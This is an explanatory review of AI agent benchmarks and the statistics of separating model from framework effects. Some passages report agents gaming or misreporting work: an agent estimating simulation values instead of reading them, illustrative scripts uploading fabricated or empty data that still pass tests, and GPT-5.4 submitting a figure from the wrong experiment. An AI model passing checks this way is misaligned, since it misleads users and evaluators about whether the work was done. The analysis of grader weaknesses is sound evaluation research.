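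More than 250 experts contributed to the benchmark, mostly by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened each proposal, engineers turned it into a runnable task and tested it, and a committee of experts checked the reference answer and the grading. The 1,490 task instances cover 960 procedures, because several instances can share one procedure and one grading program, as with 18 metal parts that an agent has to program a machine to cut. When the paper came out, 323 instances were still waiting for the final check. Only 150 are public.

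In one task, the agent opens a project in Moldex3D, a program that simulates injection moulding. It has to enter the process settings, run the simulation and report the resulting pressures, times and weights. A grading program compares each number with a hidden reference and allows a difference of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code framework, navigated the setup screens but estimated some of the values instead of reading them from finished results. It scored 0.476 out of 1.

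Programs do all the grading for 93.2% of the procedures in the released material. They usually check a requirement first and score the work only if it passes. For the metal parts, the agent gets zero if its cutting tool would collide with the workpiece. Otherwise, the program simulates the cut and measures how closely the surface matches the reference. For the remaining 6.8%, such as rendered scenes, a model that can process images answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the images.

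Running a strong agent on a single task costs $3 to $10 on average, so Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers. GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best configuration in their paper, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle tier and none of the 38 hardest tasks. The middle tier covers all 55 subfields with one task each, so a result for a single legal subfield, for example, can depend on one task.

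Newer models score higher, though it's hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for that model, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7% for Fable 5, without saying whether these are full-pass rates or average scores. In Sun and colleagues' paper, Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of tasks and had an average score of 40.5%. OpenAI's figures are therefore most likely averages that include partial credit, and comparing 59.3% with the 24.0% in the table would greatly exaggerate the progress.

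Sun and colleagues also had language models sort the failures of one configuration, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge of the field. The breakdown supports this only weakly, because missing knowledge accounts for 25% of the failures, a wrong strategy for 30%, and giving up early for 17%.

### Five frameworks and fourteen models

Agents' Last Exam is one of the few broad benchmarks whose developers varied the model and the framework separately. With GPT-5.5 as the model, five frameworks had overall pass rates between 19.1% and 24.0%, a 4.9-point range. When the models all ran in OpenClaw, an open-source framework, their pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a 16.8-point range. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of framework.

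Both spans match the paper's main table. The paper says the second covers 12 models, but the table lists 14. Two of the 14 needed a separate helper to read the screen, so their framework was slightly different, and the count of 12 may exclude them.

The ratio of three depends heavily on which models and frameworks were compared. The 14 models include cheap ones that nobody would expect to match GPT-5.5, while the five frameworks are all well-developed products or closely related to one. The five best models in OpenClaw range from 14.1% to 21.1%, and this 7.0-point spread is about the same as the 7.2-point spread across three frameworks running Opus 4.7. On a subset of 105 tasks, pass rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five frameworks range from 9.0% in OpenHands to 16.7% in Claude Code. For someone choosing among the leading models, the framework could therefore matter about as much as the model.

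This grid shows overall pass rates from part of the table. A dash marks a pairing the paper does not report.

| Framework | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 24.0% | 7.2% | – |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 20.5% | 15.1% |
| Cursor | 20.7% | – | 20.4% |

GPT-5.4 scores 13.3 points higher in OpenClaw than in Codex. Sun and colleagues leave this model out of their comparison of frameworks. GPT-5.4 also scores higher than Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw but lower in ALE-Claw, Sun and colleagues' simplified version of OpenClaw. The model and framework therefore interact, so part of the score depends on the specific combination of the two.

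It might also be a fault in the setup. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored highest in Codex (38.9%) and lowest in OpenClaw (33.1%), so Codex does not seem to be a bad match for the model in general. Changing frameworks moved GPT-5.4's score by less than six points, while the scores of different models in a single framework, OpenCode, ranged from 4.4% to 34.6%. Li and colleagues' own leaderboard therefore doesn't support their claim that the framework matters as much as the model.

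Most rows in the Agents' Last Exam table come from a single run, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of real differences. Each pass rate is a share of 152 tasks, so one task equals about 0.66 points and the 4.9-point gap between frameworks equals seven or eight tasks. Sun and colleagues repeated some configurations three times. They report how much average scores varied within each tier, usually 1 to 3 points, but not how much the overall pass rate varied.

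A rough calculation shows how much of the spread could be luck. Suppose five frameworks were equally good, and the pass rate of each varied from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. For normally distributed results, the expected gap between the best and the worst of five is

expected gap ≈ 2.33σ

If σ is 2.1 points, or about three tasks, the expected gap is 4.9 points, which is the gap Sun and colleagues observed. The true σ is unknown, but 2.1 points is possible. At a pass rate of 20%, σ could be at most √(0.2 × 0.8 / 152), or 3.2 points, if luck on one task is independent of luck on another. The order of the five frameworks could therefore be largely due to chance.

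Chance can't explain the spread between models. If all 14 models were equally good, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 3.4σ, or 11 points at the maximum σ, but the observed gap is 16.8 points. The 13.3-point gap between two frameworks running GPT-5.4 is also too large to be chance. These runs support the claims that models differ a great deal and that some pairings of model and framework work badly, but they can't show whether Codex is better than Cursor.

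The frameworks also spent different amounts. Every run had the same five-hour limit, but with GPT-5.5, Codex used $570 of input and output tokens across the three tiers, while Cursor used $180. A company might reasonably prefer Cursor's 20.7% score at about a third of the price.

### A script that passes with the wrong data

A task from a real occupation can have a grader that checks only a fragment of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* proposes that developers record four things about each task: the work activity it represents, the conditions under which the agent works, what the work must leave for the next person, and which part of that the grader checks. The paper provides a list of 18 work activities, including analysis, design, record-keeping, advising and troubleshooting. Comparing what the job requires with what the grader checks is the most useful step.

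One of the paper's three cases comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software tasks for businesses. The agent gets a local file of user records, users.csv, along with a running copy of a storage service and its login details. It has to write a working script that uploads the file to the service under a path containing the date, and the uploaded file's rows must match the original. The task represents two activities, carrying out a procedure and keeping records.

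The agent must pass six tests, which check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. None compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. The researchers wrote three bad scripts to see whether this mattered. One uploads five made-up users, another uploads only the first row, and the third scrambles every email address. All three passed all six tests. After the researchers added one check that compares the rows, the correct script still passed and the three bad ones failed.

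For a company, the bad uploads could be worse than no upload, because nothing would signal that the records were wrong. The original tests show that the agent carried out the procedure but give almost no evidence about the record-keeping, which is the purpose of the upload.

The researchers then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, an agent could change content that should have come from the source data and still pass. The problem was most common in tasks where the result was a whole collection of records. In one task, a script can pass all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting that it archived zero tickets, without ever contacting the customer-service system. These cases don't show how often real agents exploit such gaps, so the paper gives no reason to cut APEX-SWE scores by half.

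In the milder GDPval case, the agent plays a federal grant manager and produces a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. A public 54-point rubric checks the layout, topics and citations, but not whether the tool works for every type of applicant, which the instructions require. Experts who compare the whole tool with a professional's version could notice if it doesn't work for some types. In a real office, the tool would also need approval and a record of who had used it. OpenAI never claimed to test those steps, so the paper treats their absence as a limit on what the score means, not as a grading error.

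The third case, from OfficeQA Pro, has the agent find old defence spending figures in US Treasury bulletins and adjust them for inflation. The grader checks only the final number, so an agent that remembered the answer from its training would get the same mark as one that found the right tables.

### All 2,087 activities, without the actions

Wan and colleagues built the broadest evaluation suite, with requests for all 2,087 of O*NET's most detailed work activities across all 1,016 occupations. They estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

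They first searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work-related requests, which gave enough material for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. For the rest, they had a language model play a worker in each occupation and explain to an interviewer how a chatbot could save time on a task. The program wrote a request from this explanation, and another model checked that a worker could plausibly make the request and that it contained everything needed to answer it.

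The requests cover more activities than the results do. Wan and colleagues tested models on 163 activities, about 8% of the total. They used real requests for 143 of these and synthetic requests for 40, with 20 activities having both. On those 20, the two kinds of request produced fairly similar rankings of the models, with an average correlation of 0.67, so the synthetic requests are a usable but inexact substitute for real ones.

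The larger limitation is that the suite tests single replies from chat models, not the work of agents. For an activity such as "maintain medical records", a chatbot can explain how to update a record or reword an entry, but it can't open the patient's file, notice that two dates conflict and correct the wrong one. Record-keeping activities were among the worst at separating good models from bad ones, perhaps because a chat request leaves out so much of what makes them difficult.

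Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better. They are closer to what a worker would hand over and require more of what agents do, such as using tools and searching the web. Their own low-cost suite is useful for finding activities where a model gives poor advice, but it can't show whether an agent could do the work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar trade-off. Its 615 questions from business-school cases cover 24 of O*NET's 41 broader activities, including some in leadership and strategy, but the model only has to write an answer.

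### Grading an expense claim and a bathroom

Office tasks can be both realistic and checkable if the developers recreate enough of the office environment. In a task from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use that does not start from occupations, an agent submits an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, read the amount from messy receipts and trace the order through email and a bank account. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The agent also has to find employee details in an earlier report and ask the user about an inconsistency that can't be resolved from the files.

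A program can grade most of this by checking whether the finished claim contains the right amount and documents. The benchmark has about 27 checkpoints per task, and a model's judgement decides only 11.5% of the total score. This approach limits breadth, because the developers had to build 31 websites and services for 108 tasks. About 90% of those tasks came from a small team of trained annotators, who had often learned the work from tutorials. GDPval's professionals know their fields far better, but most couldn't build a working copy of their employer's accounting system.

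The best agent in that paper, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. For an expense claim, usually only the completion rate matters, since an accounts department will send back a claim with one wrong amount. Partial credit makes more sense for a draft that somebody will edit. On Patel and colleagues' business cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the grading criteria but fully answered 49.6% of the questions. A manager who wanted a first analysis might be happy with most of the incomplete answers.

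When people grade office documents, appearance can affect the result. At GDPval's launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals on 47.6% of tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. Claude was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that both models did better on visual formats than on plain text, and suggests that neat layout sways the graders. This is plausible but unproven. A client might care about layout too, but calculation errors are worse than poor formatting.

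Design work is harder to grade with a program. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client supplies an official floor plan, photos and measurements, and asks for a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture options and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A builder could not have worked from the picture, and anyone who judged it alone would have rated the work far too highly.

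The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this kind of judgement with an agent that opens the files and compares them with the professional's. The team adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human judges, at about 3%. On newer models, it accepted far more projects than people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge like this could show which of two agents is better at design, but a company that used it to decide how much design work to hand over would greatly overestimate what agents can do.

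JobBench uses a language model as the judge for all its scores. Li and colleagues compared this judge with a stronger model, and the two agreed to within 0.7 points. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with human judges would be. The risk is smaller than in the bathroom example, though, because JobBench's judge mostly checks documents for specific numbers, facts and steps of reasoning.

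Agents' Last Exam makes design tasks checkable by giving the agent a reference to match. Its guidelines reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because there is no reference to compare the result with, and recommend having the agent reproduce an existing game instead. In a film-editing task, the agent removes the green background behind a bird and places the bird over a sky to match a reference image. A program measures how well the edit preserves the bird and its outline, and an image-reading model checks that the agent edited the footage. Opus 4.7 produced a believable clip of a bird against a sky, but the clip did not match the reference and scored zero.

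That grade is fair, and anyone can reproduce it at little cost. But matching a reference is only part of a designer's job. The client with the bathroom had no reference image and was paying someone to decide how the room should look. So far, only human judges have graded that kind of work reliably, and they are so expensive that such benchmarks stay small. Epoch AI, in its review of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, points out that even these tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The agent receives the measurements and a clear brief, whereas a designer may have to visit the house and talk the client out of a bath that won't fit.

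## Which models and frameworks have been run on which benchmarks

On most benchmarks, unlike Agents' Last Exam, each team runs a model of its choice in a framework of its own, so any two scores tend to come from different models and different frameworks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026, first released in October 2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues picked nine benchmarks and nine models and searched leaderboards and papers for earlier results. They found only two of the nine benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models in the same framework.

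Judging from Kapoor and colleagues' list of earlier runs, the two benchmarks are GAIA and SWE-bench Verified. GAIA's leaderboard has many entries, but they allow few comparisons. GPT-4.1 alone appears there in more than 20 named frameworks, such as "agent 66" and "OWL++", many of which have no public description. Only one framework on the list, ShawnAgent, had been run with four of the nine models. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, had no earlier results for any of the nine models. Kapoor and colleagues run the official leaderboards for two of the other benchmarks and list no earlier results for those, so two out of seven is a fairer count than two out of nine, though still low.

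### Nine benchmarks on one system

To fill the gaps, Kapoor and colleagues ran the agents themselves, making 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, scientific computing and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Their system gives each task its own virtual machine and can run hundreds at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. A framework only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The system does the rest, including grading the answer and recording the cost of every model call. Before this, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

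Nearly all of the 12 model settings (nine models, three of them run at two levels of reasoning effort) ran on every benchmark. But six of the nine benchmarks have only one framework each in the main analysis, so their results can't show how the models would have done with a different one. Of the other three, CORE-Bench Hard and a subset of SWE-bench have results from both a specialised framework and a general one, and Online Mind2Web, which tests browsing on live websites, has results from two specialised frameworks. Most of the scores come from a single run, because the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much to repeat.

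The gaps between frameworks were widest on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The specialised framework here was SWE-agent, and the general one was a simple agent that could search the web, edit files and run code.

| Model | SWE-agent | General framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 54% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
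| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% |

SWE-agent scored higher with 11 of the 12 model settings, and its average lead over all 12 was 27 points. Luck can't explain the gaps of more than 40 points, but it could explain some of the smaller ones, since one task is worth two points. The project's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, now lists two runs of Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent, which scored 54% and 68%. That 14-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between the two frameworks for the same model.

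Those gaps may be due more to a bad match than to a weakness of general frameworks as a class. In the general framework, o3 cost $586 without solving a single task, and no OpenAI model scored above 12%, while every Claude model scored at least 24%. On GAIA, however, the same framework beat the specialised one with six of the nine model settings that ran in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort, for example, scored 64% in the general framework and 36% in the specialised one. Kapoor and colleagues put these results in an appendix and left GAIA out of their comparison because they had not run every model there. Their conclusion that general frameworks lose a lot of accuracy therefore rests on two benchmarks, and the GAIA results go against it.

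On Online Mind2Web, the better model depends on the framework. GPT-5 scored 42% in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and 32% in Browser-Use, which automates a browser. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% in SeeAct and 40% in Browser-Use. The best runs in the two frameworks differed by only about two points, but the GPT-5 run cost $171 and the Sonnet 4 run cost $1,577.

### Reasoning effort and a leaked test

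Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at lower and higher reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts. In their tables, higher effort lowered accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, left it unchanged in 4 and raised it in 15. This is about what one would expect from single runs if the setting made no consistent difference. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a little too strong, because the 21 comparisons without improvement include the 4 ties.

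A few of the changes were large. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, o4-mini went from 31% at low effort to 58% at high effort. But the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, now lists 53% and 65%, which reduces the gain from 27 points to 12. "High" effort was only 4,096 tokens for the Claude models, and OpenAI does not disclose what its settings mean, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

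The airline tasks in τ-bench have an agent change bookings for simulated customers while following the airline's rules. The benchmark's official code includes a framework that first shows the model some worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on runs with this framework before finding that the examples included tasks from the test itself. They found the leak, which nobody could have spotted from the pass rates alone, by using a language model to search the trajectories for problems. They threw out all the results from those runs.

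The search also found that on three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed attempts had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These attempts count the same as wrong answers in a pass rate. Some of the agents might have failed anyway, so the figures don't show how much higher the scores would be without these obstacles.

### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In November 2025, the Princeton team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialised framework, and reported 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. The team checked the result and described it in a December post, *CORE-Bench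 is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table gives the automatic scores for the four models that ran in both frameworks, using the better reasoning setting in CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 solved 35 of the 45 tasks and Opus 4.1 solved 19.

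Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, and an answer with a tiny rounding difference failed. Some other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online. That raised the score to 95%, with two tasks unsolved, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

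These mistakes had little effect when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to encounter them. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* results page, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is the only entry with a hand-checked score. Its 95% score therefore can't be compared with the other scores, where correct answers may still be marked wrong.

The team was unsure why the framework mattered so much. They suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weak models but hinder strong ones. Later results fit neither idea very well. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected the benchmark, removed shortcuts and added ten tasks, for a total of 39. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The newer Opus 4.6 scored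 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code. The Claude models used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, so these comparisons aren't strictly controlled, though the Opus 4.6 result shows that CORE-Agent doesn't hold back every strong model.

CORE-Agent seems to suit GPT-5.4 badly. At the same medium reasoning effort, the model scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in OpenAI's Codex. One of its failures in CORE-Agent involved both a fault in the framework and the model's response to it. In a task with medical data, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published figures and submitted one from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found a similar fault in CORE-Agent, replaced the links and passed.

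### What the agents did differently

Nadgir and colleagues also used a language model to examine how agents reached their answers in 390 trajectories. Many questions concern a figure in a paper. An agent can often answer them from the numbers the code prints, or it can draw the figure and have a model read the image. Opus 4.5 relied on the image in 3% of its attempts in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, the share was 1% in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent.

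When the paper's code had run cleanly, the agent passed 93% of the time by reading the image. It passed only about half the time when it turned to an image after giving up on the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks.

In one task, the agent had to recover a result about who shares political news. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code found the two scripts behind the figure, ran them and calculated the group averages directly. In CORE-Agent, Opus drew the figure and used an image model to read it. The image model named the wrong group, but Opus caught the error by repeating the calculation in Python. In OpenCode, an open-source framework, Opus tried to build a software package that the task didn't need and ran out of time.

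Frameworks also differed in how agents dealt with broken code. Agents found the cause and fixed it in 82% of attempts with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent. They passed 95% of the time when they did this and 68% when they rewrote the program from scratch. The gap in pass rates was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that harder tasks don't explain it. But agents may rewrite only after several fixes have failed, so discouraging rewrites might not help much.

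Two frameworks can have the same score and fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven tasks in each, but only one task failed in both. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that frameworks change which tasks a model can solve. That is likely, given the differences in method, but some of the disagreement could be chance. They reran several agents five times, but only ones that used Codex, so it isn't clear how often CORE-Agent would fail on different tasks if it were rerun.

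### Ranking whole agents

*The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which Elron Bandel of IBM Research introduced in May 2026, ranks pairs of framework and model instead of models alone. It covers five frameworks, five models and six benchmarks of coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. All the agents have the same resource limits and success criteria, and none is tuned for a particular benchmark.

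The benchmarks and frameworks were not built to work together, so Bandel's team put a common layer between them. In this layer, every benchmark task has three parts: what the agent should do, what it should know and which actions it may take. Each framework then presents these to its model in its own way. The layer makes conditions more equal but also changes them, so scores may differ from those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards.

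The top five pairs at launch were:

| Framework | Model | Average success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

Opus 4.5 did better in a framework built on OpenAI's software than in Anthropic's own, which is another reason to doubt that tuning explains the CORE-Bench result. Its scores in this study span 11 points across four frameworks. In the ReAct + Shortlisting framework, which first narrows down the list of tools the model sees, replacing Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro left the average score unchanged and cut the cost by more than 80%. Shortlisting improved results for every model in the study.

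Bandel nevertheless describes the choice of model as the main influence on the results. The top five pairs can't show this, because they are the best of 25 possible pairs and four of them use the same model. The open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, trailed the closed ones by 18 to 29 points on average, which fits Bandel's view. But including weaker models makes the choice of model look more influential, as it does on Agents' Last Exam.

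### The price of a full grid

Suppose someone wanted to run 10 models in 5 frameworks on 9 benchmarks, with 3 repetitions to help separate real differences from luck. That would take

10 × 5 × 9 × 3 = 1,350 benchmark runs.

Kapoor and colleagues' average cost per run ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to $452 on Online Mind2Web. At their averages, running all nine benchmarks once costs $1,719. The grid of ten models, five frameworks and three repetitions needs 150 such sets, which would cost about $258,000, more than six times what they spent. The nine benchmarks have 1,117 tasks in the versions they used, so the agents would make 167,550 attempts. A sixth framework would add about $52,000, and a fourth repetition about $86,000.

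Expensive models could push the total much higher. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half their budget. Newer benchmarks could also raise the total because their tasks are longer. Sun and colleagues report that a strong agent costs $3 to $10 per task, so running the same 150 sets on the 150 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam would cost between $67,500 and $225,000 for that benchmark alone.

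Some combinations of framework and model go untested because vendors build frameworks for their own models. On Princeton's leaderboard, Claude Code has run only four models, all of them Claude, while the open-source CORE-Agent has run 24 model settings from several companies. The top four entries on a coding leaderboard from the company Snorkel AI are all GPT models in Codex or Claude models in Claude Code, so a reader can't tell whether their rank is due to the model or the framework. Another Snorkel AI leaderboard ranks each framework by its best pass rate "regardless of which model it ran", so a good framework that has run only weak models will rank low.

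Even a framework designed to accept any model often fails to work with a particular one. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many frameworks relied on, so developers had to change their code before they could test either model. Companies that host models can also change them without notice. Together AI, for example, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the change used different models. If an agent exceeds a provider's usage limit and the framework doesn't report the error, the grader may mark the answer wrong.

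If everyone published trajectories, researchers could find many of these faults and reuse each other's runs. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs, encrypted to keep the answers out of future models' training data. Such openness is rare. In its post on CORE-Bench, the Princeton team complains that most companies' results don't even name the framework.

A much cheaper option is to fix one framework and vary only the model. SWE-bench does this in its "Bash Only" ranking, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which uses the same framework, the top three models scored between 96.2% and 97.0% in September, a difference of four tasks out of 500. The ranking holds only for that framework, and at these scores it no longer separates the best models.

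Princeton University's leaderboard has grown to 26,597 attempts, but the team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliably agents perform. Without up-to-date results for every pairing of model and framework, researchers have tried to separate the effects of models and frameworks by running regressions on incomplete leaderboard data, or by testing each of a few models with each of a few frameworks in smaller experiments.

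## Separating model from framework in leaderboard data

Suppose model A scores 70 in framework 1 and model B scores 60 in framework 2, and nobody has run either model in the other framework. The 10-point gap could come from the models, the frameworks or both. If each score is simply a model part plus a framework part, the two runs establish only that

(model A − model B) + (framework 1 − framework 2) = 10

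There is one equation and two unknowns, so every split that adds up to 10 fits the data exactly. Here are four of them, with the score each predicts for model A in framework 2.

| Model A's lead over B | Framework 1's lead over 2 | Predicted score of A in framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| −5 | 15 | 55 |

In the last row, B is the better model despite its lower score. One extra run, of either model A in framework 2 or model B in framework 1, would show which row is correct. But a single run can be off by several points, so telling 65 from 60 might take a few repetitions.

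Running both missing pairings would also test whether the model and framework effects add. Suppose A scores 65 in framework 2. If the effects add, B should score 65 in framework 1. If B scores 50 instead, A leads by 20 points in framework 1 (70 to 50) and by 5 in framework 2 (65 to 60), so no single number describes how much better A is. The 15-point difference between those leads is an interaction between model and framework.

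Leaderboards have far more gaps than this, but they also allow indirect comparisons. If a third model has run in both frameworks and scored 5 points higher in framework 1, then A is 5 points better than B, provided the frameworks help every model equally. Longer chains work the same way, but each link adds random variation from another run and relies on the same assumption. Where no chain connects two models, the data can't be used to compare them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statistical method may still produce an estimate, but the estimate then comes from the method's built-in assumptions.

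Real leaderboards can include very few of the possible pairings of framework and model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a single usable model name for only 61 of them. Those 61 involved 34 frameworks and 30 models, which could form 1,020 pairings, but only 55 of these occurred.

### Do frameworks explain more than models?

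Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, tried to measure the two contributions with a regression on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has run many models in two frameworks per benchmark. They predicted the log-odds of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a pass rate p. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%, on the view that gains near the top are harder to achieve. They started with

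log-odds of accuracy = benchmark constant + b × log(price)

A regression on benchmark and price gave an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that the two explain about half the variation, after a penalty for the number of variables. Gundlach and colleagues then added a constant for each model in one regression and for each framework in another. The framework constants raised the adjusted R² more than the model constants did. Including both, in either order, gave similar results. They conclude that frameworks explain more of the variation in their data than models do, though they call their work a first pass.

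The comparison favours frameworks, because most of them ran on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues put the benchmark constants in first so that a framework would get no credit for an easy benchmark. But nearly every benchmark still has its own framework constant, while each model gets one constant for all the benchmarks. If a model is good at coding and poor at browsing the web, the regression leaves that difference unexplained, whereas the constant for the SWE-agent framework only has to fit coding tasks.

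The result also depends on the leaderboard's general-purpose agent, the only framework that ran almost everywhere. A specialised framework's constant mostly reflects its lead over this agent on the same tasks, and the agent scored very poorly with some models, such as o3 on the SWE-bench subset. A better general-purpose agent would have made the choice of framework look less important. Gundlach and colleagues note that a baseline without tools would have made it look more important.

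Strong models often cost more, so the regression attributes part of their advantage to price. It therefore shows which choice matters more for value for money, and the answer could be different for accuracy alone. In the strongest cases, a specialised framework is estimated to reach a given accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which is also a measure of value for money. Gundlach and colleagues equate this saving with roughly two years of progress in models.

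Hardy and colleagues analysed a larger version of the same leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 frameworks, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They let the effects of models and frameworks differ between benchmarks, and did not adjust for price. They found about even odds that frameworks vary more than models overall. The claim that frameworks matter more therefore doesn't hold up well under a different analysis of much the same data.

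They did find an 84% probability that frameworks vary more than models in which tasks they help with. A new framework may leave the total score about the same but change which tasks the agent solves. This fits the CORE-Bench runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 got the same score in two frameworks but failed different tasks.

Liu and colleagues modeled each SWE-bench Verified score as the sum of a model effect and a framework effect, using 20 connected pairings of 10 frameworks and 7 models. Model effects spanned 47.9 points and framework effects spanned 37.6. The sum explained 98.9% of the variation in scores, but this figure is inflated because the fit has 16 free parameters for only 20 scores. Fitting that many parameters to random scores would give an R² of about 79% on average. Adjusted for the number of parameters, the R² is about 95%.

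Even a fit that close can miss interactions between framework and model. Liu and colleagues found nine cases where two frameworks had each run the same two models, and tested whether one framework's lead was the same with both. The lead differed significantly in six cases. For example, Agentless beat a framework listed as epam-ai-run when both used GPT-4o but lost to it when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a swing of about 75 tasks out of 500.

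This reversal, however, depends on which epam-ai-run submissions are counted. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure averages three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Agentless solved 254 with that model, so it would have scored higher with both models if only the weakest submission had been counted. The framework had probably changed between submissions while keeping its name. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, so some of the six interactions might not appear again if the runs were repeated.

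### One ability for the model and one for the framework

*Agent Psychometrics* takes a different approach, based on the results of individual tasks. It uses item response theory, a method from exams such as the SAT that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat the agent as the test-taker and split its ability in two:

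chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + framework ability − task difficulty))

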